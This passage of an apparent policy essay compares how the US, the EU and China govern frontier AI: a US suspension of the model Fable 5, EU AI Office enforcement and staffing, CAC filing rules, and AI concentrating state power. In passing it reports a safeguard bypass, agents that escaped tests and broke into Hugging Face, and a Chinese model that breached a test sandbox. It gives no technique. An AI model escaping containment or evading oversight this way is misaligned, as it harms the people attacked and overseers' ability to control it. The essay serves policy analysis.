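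Early access might not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic says that the US government and Britain's AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Amazon's researchers still found a way to bypass them. The executive order covers assessing how capable a model is, but it sets no standard for how well a company must safeguard a capable model and no procedure for when someone finds a bypass after release. Officials could therefore meet every deadline in the order and be no better prepared for another case like Fable 5.

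### Comparing the order with a product recall

Anthropic objected to "recalling" a widely used product over one narrow weakness. American recall law shows what a more accountable version of the June order might have looked like.

Before ordering a car recall, the federal safety agency must find that the vehicle breaks a safety standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. If the manufacturer will not act voluntarily, the agency gives it the information behind an initial decision and publishes a notice of that decision. The manufacturer can respond before the decision becomes final, and can then challenge the order in court. The agency also publishes recall notices, so other manufacturers can check whether their cars have the same fault.

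This procedure is fair but much too slow for a dangerous AI model. Investigations of car defects often take many months, and a new model might be obsolete before the agency finished. If cars were the only comparison, Lutnick would have a good argument for skipping such a procedure.

The law on medicines is a better guide because it lets officials act before holding a hearing. The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, but must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot delegate this power, so one identifiable person is accountable for its use. Under the law on medical devices, the FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device immediately if it finds a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death, but it must offer a hearing within ten days. The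 FDA must cancel the order if the grounds prove inadequate.

Under a similar rule, Lutnick could have sent the same order on 12 June, but Anthropic would have had a hearing by 22 June where it could argue that other models produced the same results. Officials would have had to answer with evidence, in a closed session if necessary, and an unjustified suspension might have ended eight days earlier. If the danger was real, the government would have lost only some officials' time. Regulators can act quickly and still explain themselves. When agencies recommended what became a ten-day pause of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, they announced the reason the same day.

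The analogy has limits. Unlike medicines, AI models do not need advance approval (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). When a problem appears, officials may therefore know much less about a model than the FDA would about a drug. The FDA can also compare injuries with the number of people treated, whereas officials judging a newly discovered bypass have to estimate damage that has not yet happened.

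There is also no agreed definition of a serious defect in an AI model. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A published scale would help officials explain a suspension without revealing the technique, and help other companies judge their own models. Those companies could not tell from Lutnick's letter what to fix.

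But regulators should be wary of adopting the companies' scale unchanged. Its first criterion compares a bypass with what other widely available models can already do. If every company released a dangerous model, a bypass of any one of them would add little to what attackers could get elsewhere, so it would score low even though the overall danger had grown. A public standard would also need a fixed limit on how much harm a bypass may make possible, whatever competitors have released.

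### Speed without reasons

The American government acted very quickly. Officials say that Amazon's researchers found the weakness after the release, so the government took at most three days from warning to decision. The decision was also easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended. Acting quickly could limit the damage if officials were right, but it could not establish that they were right or show other developers how to avoid the same treatment.

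The record on expertise is mixed. Government researchers could test the repair, but the warning came from a company, whose chief executive passed it to officials. Accountability was poor because officials published neither their reasons nor their test results, and no independent body reviewed the evidence before the suspension ended. Tech Jack Solutions reports that House members of both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to demand the legal and technical basis for the order. Members could use such a letter to put political pressure on Lutnick, but not to lift the suspension.

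The order is some evidence of long-term choice, because the administration restrained one of America's most valuable AI companies and accepted the disruption to the company's customers. The evidence is weaker because the Pentagon was already feuding with the company. The order set back coordination, because it withdrew the models from every other country without warning and treated a hospital in an allied country the same as a Chinese intelligence agency.

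## The EU AI Act: legal powers after a long legislative process

The AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states, gives the European Union the legal powers over frontier models that Britain lacks. European officials have to follow a published procedure when they use those powers, unlike the American officials who suspended Fable 5. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act through its AI Office. It could start enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law.

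### Sixty-three months

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 19 |
| Negotiators agree on the text | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties on model providers begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |

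The original proposal sorted AI by its use. Software for ranking job applicants would count as high-risk, while a spam filter would face almost no duties. This works well for a product with one purpose, but a general-purpose model has no particular use until a customer gives it one. After ChatGPT made this gap obvious, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead because they wanted to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. Negotiators settled on binding duties in December.

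European legislators therefore needed only about a year after ChatGPT to agree on rules for a technology they had not planned to regulate. The rules then took almost 32 months to become enforceable. In the first eight months, lawyers finished the text and legislators passed it. The other 24 were a deliberate grace period, with a year before the duties applied and another before the Commission could penalize violations. Companies needed time to learn what the duties meant, and the AI Office needed time to hire people, since the Commission had set it up only in January 2024, according to the OECD.

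Frontier models changed greatly in the meantime. When the Commission made its proposal, the best-known model was GPT-3, which wrote plausible paragraphs but often lost coherence. A few months before the Act entered into force, leading models still needed human help with long tasks. In July 2026, about three weeks before the Commission could start enforcing the rules, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

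The second year of the grace period probably did more harm than the first. AISI earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete nearly triples in a year, and later estimated that it grows almost sixfold. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and most of those models will be obsolete by then.

### How the office supervises a model

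The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations, or roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters would stay below the threshold if it trained on 10 trillion tokens (6 × 10^24 operations) but exceed it with 20 trillion (1.2 × 10^25).

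The computing power used to train a model is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. It misses some important improvements, such as letting a finished model reason for longer before answering, which makes the model more capable without adding to the training total. The Act allows for errors in both directions. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to count. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

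Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act describes these extra duties in only a few lines, so independent experts drafted a code of practice to fill in the detail. The Commission published it in July 2025, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

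A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security promises to write down in advance how it will judge risks, to send the AI Office a report on each new model before releasing it, and to report a serious cyber breach within five days. The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it will have to show in some other way that it obeys the law.

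The code is stronger than the White House accord because companies report to a public authority, not just to their own boards. Its main weakness is that each company proposes its own standard for acceptable risk. A company could set a lax standard and meet it, and officials would then need enough expertise to explain why the standard was wrong.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how officials can escalate if they doubt a company's account. They begin by requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts raises a formal alert, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. The company must then give them access, which can include the source code. Finally, officials can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the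 model. Before ordering this, they can discuss the problem with the company and make its promises legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent is more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. A company can face the same maximum for refusing to hand over data or open its model to evaluators, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico's. That is sensible, because a company with something to hide might choose to pay a much smaller fine rather than cooperate.

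### Changing the rules without a new law

The Commission can change parts of this system without restarting the legislative process. One way is a delegated act, a rule the Commission writes under a power lent by legislators. It can use one to change the computing threshold or add other measures of a model's ability. The rule takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend by another three. The Commission cannot use a delegated act to create a new kind of duty or raise the maximum fine.

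Experts can revise the code of practice too, which makes it the easiest way to deal with a newly discovered danger, but companies may refuse to sign the new version. The Commission can also issue guidelines on how it interprets the Act, as it did in July 2025 to explain which models count as general-purpose. Guidelines are quick to write but do not bind the courts, and they can still arrive late. When a ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, the guidelines explaining it were only a draft, open for comment until January, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

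This flexibility partly addresses the pacing problem. If the Commission finds that dangerous models need less computing power than legislators expected, it could lower the threshold within months. But it depends on the AI Office's staff to notice this first.

### A small office

In May 2024 the Commission said its AI Office would have more than 140 employees when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About half a year before the duties on model providers began, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, of whom around 30 were implementing the Act. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put the staff at more than 140 in 2026, so the office seems to have taken about two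 years to reach the size announced for its opening. Over 40 of the staff were in the AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds.

Other counts of the safety unit's staff are slightly lower: Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36, and tportal gives 37. About ten companies make the most advanced models, so the unit has fewer than four people per company, including managers. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the work will probably need more than 150. Advocates of strict enforcement may exaggerate the staff required, but hiring enough people to reach even half of these totals would roughly double the unit.

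Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in September 2025, explains why the office has struggled to hire. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, to people who could earn far more at an AI company. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance their nationalities, while Britain's AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many of its technical jobs. At least two of the AI Office's staff left for AISI in 2025.

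The office attracted some good researchers, including from Oxford and Google, and in 2024 it recruited 27 technology specialists. Its senior posts took longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the director of the whole office also ran the unit. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but none in AI safety. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty nine months later. The Commission did not announce that Alessandro Abate of Oxford University had the job until around the time enforcement began.

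The AI Office is growing slowly. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Two months later MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more. These plans may overlap, but Dagens PS counted only about 145 staff in August 2026. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says the office was then adding 38 people. That number is so close to the size of the safety unit that it may include some people who already worked there.

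The office's latest recruitment call, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), offered about 40 enforcement posts over 2027. It sought specialists in model evaluation, security and loss of control, along with lawyers, paralegals and administrators. Initial contracts were for one year and could be extended to six years. The number of posts depended on a budget that EU institutions had not yet agreed. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, five weeks after the enforcement powers began.

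### First questions to the companies

The Commission needed its new powers. European regulators could examine only what companies chose to show them, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* points out. In spring 2026 the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to the model, while AISI was testing it. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, and Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

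The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August.

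It is a little unclear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler says the office titled them "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request but can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Commission can also fine a provider for not answering. Virkkunen says the companies replied when she asked them about safety.

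She told TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the office had put safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. It asked how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It also asked another group of about 20 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq says this second group had more than 30 companies, and that none of them had published adequate summaries of their data or joined informal talks with the office.

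The office also sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work. This was a good use of a small staff, because if companies follow similar methods, officials can compare the results without repeating every test.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's break-ins, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and Virkkunen said they sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

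Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these break-ins, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But the Act's drafters expected providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and Virkkunen says the rules cover all of it. According to Stan, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, and the exemption is harder to apply to a model that customers can already use. If the courts take the narrower view, Europe will have the same gap as Britain, whose evaluators see models only shortly before release.

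In early November the office was still analysing the companies' first replies, and Virkkunen said formal investigations were a possible next step. Before August, researchers and campaigners had urged her in a letter to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

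The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests that penalties under the AI Act will take about two years from the opening of a case. The Digital Services Act began imposing duties on large online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X that December but did not fine the company until December 2025. At the same pace, an AI Act case opened in early 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029. The fine would still punish the company, but the model that caused the problem would probably be long out of use.

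People also disagree about what the office should investigate. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because they were in the headlines. She is right that the Act covers other harms, including discrimination, but with so few people, the safety unit has good reason to start with the dangers that national regulators are least equipped to handle.

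### The Omnibus delay

In 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These rules will require providers to manage risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the systems. They were due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delays do not affect the rules for frontier models, but they test whether the EU will accept costs now for protection later.

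The Commission's defence is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. Without a standard, a small company selling recruitment software would have to decide for itself how accurate its product had to be. It might pay for an assessment, then have to pay for another if the standard later required something different. Enforcing rules that nobody can confidently interpret would also favour large companies, which can afford more lawyers.

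Critics think the Commission gave in to pressure. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. Also in July, over 50 civil society organisations, experts and academics had opposed such a move and urged the Commission to concentrate on implementing the law, in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by Open Future and EDRi. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), a think tank's review of European digital policy, describes demands for deregulation from industry and member states, along with pressure from trade negotiations.

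The standards were late, as the Commission said, but the Act allows it to write "common specifications" that serve the same purpose when standards bodies fail to deliver. Writing them would have required many technical experts, and the Commission was already short of them. This shortage made delay more likely, as did industry pressure.

The final dates also favoured industry. Christoph explains that the original proposal tied the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates, so companies get the whole delay even if the standards arrive early. But companies can plan for fixed dates, and the Commission cannot use late standards to extend the delay.

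The same package shows how quickly the EU can act when the harm is visible. In January 2026 manipulated sexual images made with Musk's Grok chatbot appeared on X, and by December an EU-wide ban on AI systems that generate such images was in force. This fits American research on natural disasters, in which voters rewarded relief but not preparedness. Someone rejected by a badly designed hiring system in 2027 may never find out why, so there is little public anger to make legislators hurry.

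The EU's best long-term decision was to leave the duties on frontier models unchanged, even though the chief executives had asked for a pause in those too and the US government was hostile. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. The EU therefore risked retaliation by starting enforcement on time. The decision was easier because most frontier developers are foreign, though France's Mistral has to follow the same rules.

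### Questions before orders

The AI Office acted much faster than the EU legislated, but much more slowly than the American government did in June. It sent its first general questions 39 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and its specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic 113 days after. It had no enforcement powers for the first 17 days after the disclosure. Careful questioning is a reasonable first step when a company's models are not causing immediate damage, but the office has not yet had to show how it would handle a model that is causing such damage.

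European officials have some of the expertise they need, but not enough. The AI Office has not yet publicly shown that it can choose its own tests for a frontier model and find something the developer missed, which AISI has done many times. Its best chance of catching up may be to use the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members can carry out evaluations for it. The panel had met only once when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

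Accountability is the EU's greatest strength. Before ordering a company to restrict a model, officials must state their grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an emergency, they can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Anthropic lacked roughly this protection in June. The EU's Court of Justice can review the decision and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Employees of AI companies can report violations confidentially through a new whistleblower tool.

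The public can see less of the process than the companies can. The Commission did not publish a list of the companies it questioned in August. In September 2025, it closed applications for the Act's Advisory Forum, which gives civil society and industry a formal voice. In April 2026, campaigners were still protesting about the delay in setting up the Forum, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The Forum held its second meeting in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

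The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States and promotes Europe's own AI industry. A commissioner could quietly drop a strong case against an American company to avoid tariffs. The company would have no reason to complain, and there would be no decision for the court to review.

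## China: fast rules under party control

China put rules on generative AI into force in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU took 44 months from ChatGPT's release to make its rules for general-purpose models enforceable. Chinese regulators have the speed that Suleyman and Bhaskar want from a state, and they have a power over public chatbots that British officials lack. But they have used that power mainly to control content, and almost nobody outside the Communist Party can hold them to account.

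### Five rules in five years

| Rules on | Draft published | In force | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 186 |
| Synthetic media, such as deepfakes | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 347 |
| Generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 14 September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 352 |
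| Human-like interaction services | 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 200 |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the work on all five. It can move fast because it issues such rules itself, often with other ministries, without a vote in the legislature. Each rule is also much narrower than the EU's AI Act. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is a fairer comparison. It took effect about eleven months after the Grok scandal, so China's lead on narrow rules is modest.

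China has no general AI law, and its officials worry about the pacing problem too. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against writing such a law, partly because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. In August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to NDTV's *Explained*. In September, the state security minister called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) said the technology was outpacing existing laws.

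Chinese regulators save time by writing general requirements and leaving the details to technical committees (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*). The 2023 measures told companies to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" but included no test for compliance. A standards committee called TC260 published one in February 2024, so for about six months companies had a legal duty to comply but no official way to check whether they did. There was no such gap for the labelling rules, which took effect on the same day as their technical standard.

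The newest rules cover AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. The CAC took comments on its draft for 29 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. The draft would have made a human employee take over any conversation in which a user clearly brought up self-harm. Concordia AI reports that the final version requires the company to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules for minors became stricter, with a ban on virtual partners.

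California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, more than two months before the CAC published its draft. Chinese policy experts often cite the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot character.

### How a chatbot gets permission

Before a company offers the Chinese public a chatbot, it generally has to file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can reject the filing. The company tests the model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the model with their own questions, and the national office makes the final decision. The CAC had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024.

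TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets out what the company must test. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", a heading that covers inciting people to overthrow the government but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the others concern unfair business practices or personal rights such as privacy.

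The company writes at least 2,000 questions about these risks, picks at least 1,000 at random and has people check the model's answers. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions. But it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

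The 31 risks do not include the ability to design a pathogen or break into a computer network. The pass mark would be useless for such dangers, because one good set of instructions for a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, while 100 rude or biased answers in 1,000 are a nuisance. China's first national standards on AI security followed in 2025 and kept the focus on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Political limits appear even in the draft rules on AI companions, which barred content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026).

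The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. If a Chinese company's agents escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, the filing system would not cover them.

Still, the system is valuable to Chinese officials because it already lets the CAC decide which models the public can use. The CAC could add tests for hacking or biological weapons by having TC260 revise a technical document, but whether the CAC could judge the results is less certain.

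### Who can test for danger

In written guidance, Chinese officials have taken seriously the possibility of losing control of AI. According to NDTV, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 raised the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added a principle of preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) place these newer worries alongside the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. TC260 published a third version of the framework in September 2026. The frameworks are guidance and carry no penalties.

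Binding rules for AI agents may follow. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says a May 2026 policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety. However, a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

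It is unclear how many people at the CAC could evaluate a frontier model, but the agency seems to depend on others. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the regulator relies on the "technically powerful" TC260. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, meaning that the people who can test models are not the ones with power. It concludes that China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks, and that this is likely to hamper the country's new AI dialogue with the United States.

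Most of the relevant work happens outside the CAC. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with its own test results. It worked with Concordia, which also runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. The lab has useful expertise but is an imperfect judge because it develops models itself. China's counterpart to the British AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions and does no testing of its own.

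The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is closer to a government tester. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's safety benchmark included topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but the results it published for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In February 2026 the academy added frontier risks to the benchmark, in what Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls the most comprehensive overhaul yet. The academy invites companies to register for its assessments, so a company with a worrying model can decline.

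Voluntary commitments have not filled the gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek had not joined a later set of domestic commitments. In August 2026 researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, had bypassed the limits of a British AISI test environment. This gave British officials the kind of direct evidence about a leading Chinese model that the CAC's filing tests were not designed to produce.

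### Who can object

Chinese courts can hold AI companies to account. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found an AI image service liable for copying the Japanese character Ultraman. The courts do much less to restrain the regulator. A company can sue over a particular decision, such as a fine, but the law on administrative litigation does not let it challenge a ministry's rules themselves. Judges also work under the party's leadership.

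The press is no better placed to criticize the CAC, because the regulator's head is also a senior official in the department that supervises newspapers. Zhuang Rongwen has led the CAC since 2018 and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society.

This control can deprive the government of information as well as criticism. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who noticed something alarming might remember Li and keep quiet. Western companies can silence their staff too, but their engineers have more places to report what they saw.

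Experts have more freedom, provided they offer advice and do not challenge the party. Three groups of legal scholars have published complete drafts of an AI law. The latest, from Nanjing University, would give rights to people affected by AI, limit the state's use of it and prohibit "large-scale unlawful surveillance". The government largely decides what is lawful, so this ban would leave it plenty of room. According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate has had little influence on policy.

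Companies seem to have the most influence when regulators consult on draft rules. The 2023 draft on generative AI required content to be true and accurate, while the final version only requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The companion rules changed in a similar way. Singer and Sheehan say that Chinese AI companies may face the heaviest compliance burden in the world, but that regulators have spent three years streamlining it to protect competitiveness. Consulting companies is useful because they know which requirements are unworkable. It works less well when companies and the public want different things, because ordinary people cannot vote out the officials who decide.

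Companies also cannot rely on the rules as written. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a Concordia report, *State of AI Safety in China* (2025), which describes enforcement as "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven". The post also describes how regulators halted the stock-market debut of the finance company Ant in 2020, after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulation. They acted two days before trading was due to start. Few governments could stop a national champion so quickly, but the timing made the decision look like punishment for Ma's criticism.

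### When rulers need fewer people

The main objection to stronger states is that advanced AI could make this kind of rule easier everywhere. Even a dictator needs people to pay taxes, staff the ministries and carry out orders, and those people can refuse. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million, yet on 9 October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march. A government with AI that could read every message would need far fewer informers, and one with automated police would not depend on officers' willingness to obey.

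In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson compare the power of the state with the power of society. When the state is much weaker, it cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights, and they call it an absent Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. When it is much stronger, it becomes a despotic Leviathan that nobody can restrain. They argue that liberty survives only in the corridor between these extremes, where the state is strong and society is strong enough to control it.

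In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson place China on the despotic side and Britain and the United States inside the corridor. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to trace countries' positions through history and gets the same result, with China leaving the corridor after 1949. This is weak confirmation, because the models were probably trained on text about the book.

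Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that equals or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They argue that it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. If governments adopt it first, officials could monitor everyone cheaply and enforce every law perfectly. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them with discretion. For example, American drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and police usually ignore it. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the federal safety agency could see every case, and Tesla had to recall the software.

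AI could also concentrate power within the government. If software makes most official decisions, whoever controls its instructions no longer has to persuade thousands of civil servants. Bullock and colleagues consider this centralisation perhaps the most serious of the ways AI could turn government agencies against the public. Citizens could also lose influence, because a ruler whose economy ran on AI would have less to fear from a strike. The paper cites research suggesting that factory employment helped to spread democracy because industrial workers could organise easily and were hard to suppress.

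The likelihood of this remains very uncertain. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford academic, describes how AGI could break democratic institutions but calls it a tail risk. No existing AI could replace a whole civil service or police force. But the objection does not require complete automation, because a ruler who needs half as many loyal officials is already harder to resist.

### Can restraint keep up?

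Acemoglu and Robinson reply that state and society can grow stronger together. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament gained firm control over taxation, and the government then raised far more tax than earlier kings had. People paid partly because their representatives had agreed to the taxes, so in this case restraint made the state more capable.

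The same could happen with AI, but only if the institutions that check the government become more capable along with it. A judge who reviews an automated decision, for example, needs the system's records and someone who can interpret them. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, AI whose reasoning people can inspect, and human officials who remain responsible for important decisions. But a government can easily make officials responsible in name only. An official who approves 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each.

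Control of the government's AI also has to stay divided, so that no single office can redirect all of it. As in Collingridge's dilemma, the limits that protect liberty have to be set early. Citizens and staff can bargain for such limits while the government still depends on them, but once it no longer does, it has little reason to agree to any.

The CAC both tests models and polices speech, so making it better at testing could also make it a better censor. AISI does not work on freedom of speech, and it can test a model for hacking ability without knowing anything about ordinary people. Democracies can avoid strengthening censorship in this way by keeping model testing separate from the policing of speech.

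That separation will be harder to maintain if dangerous models spread. Once open models with dangerous abilities are on millions of computers, controlling them may require officials to watch what people do at home. Building the capacity to deal with companies early may therefore protect liberty by reducing the need for mass surveillance later.

### Democracies can leave the corridor too

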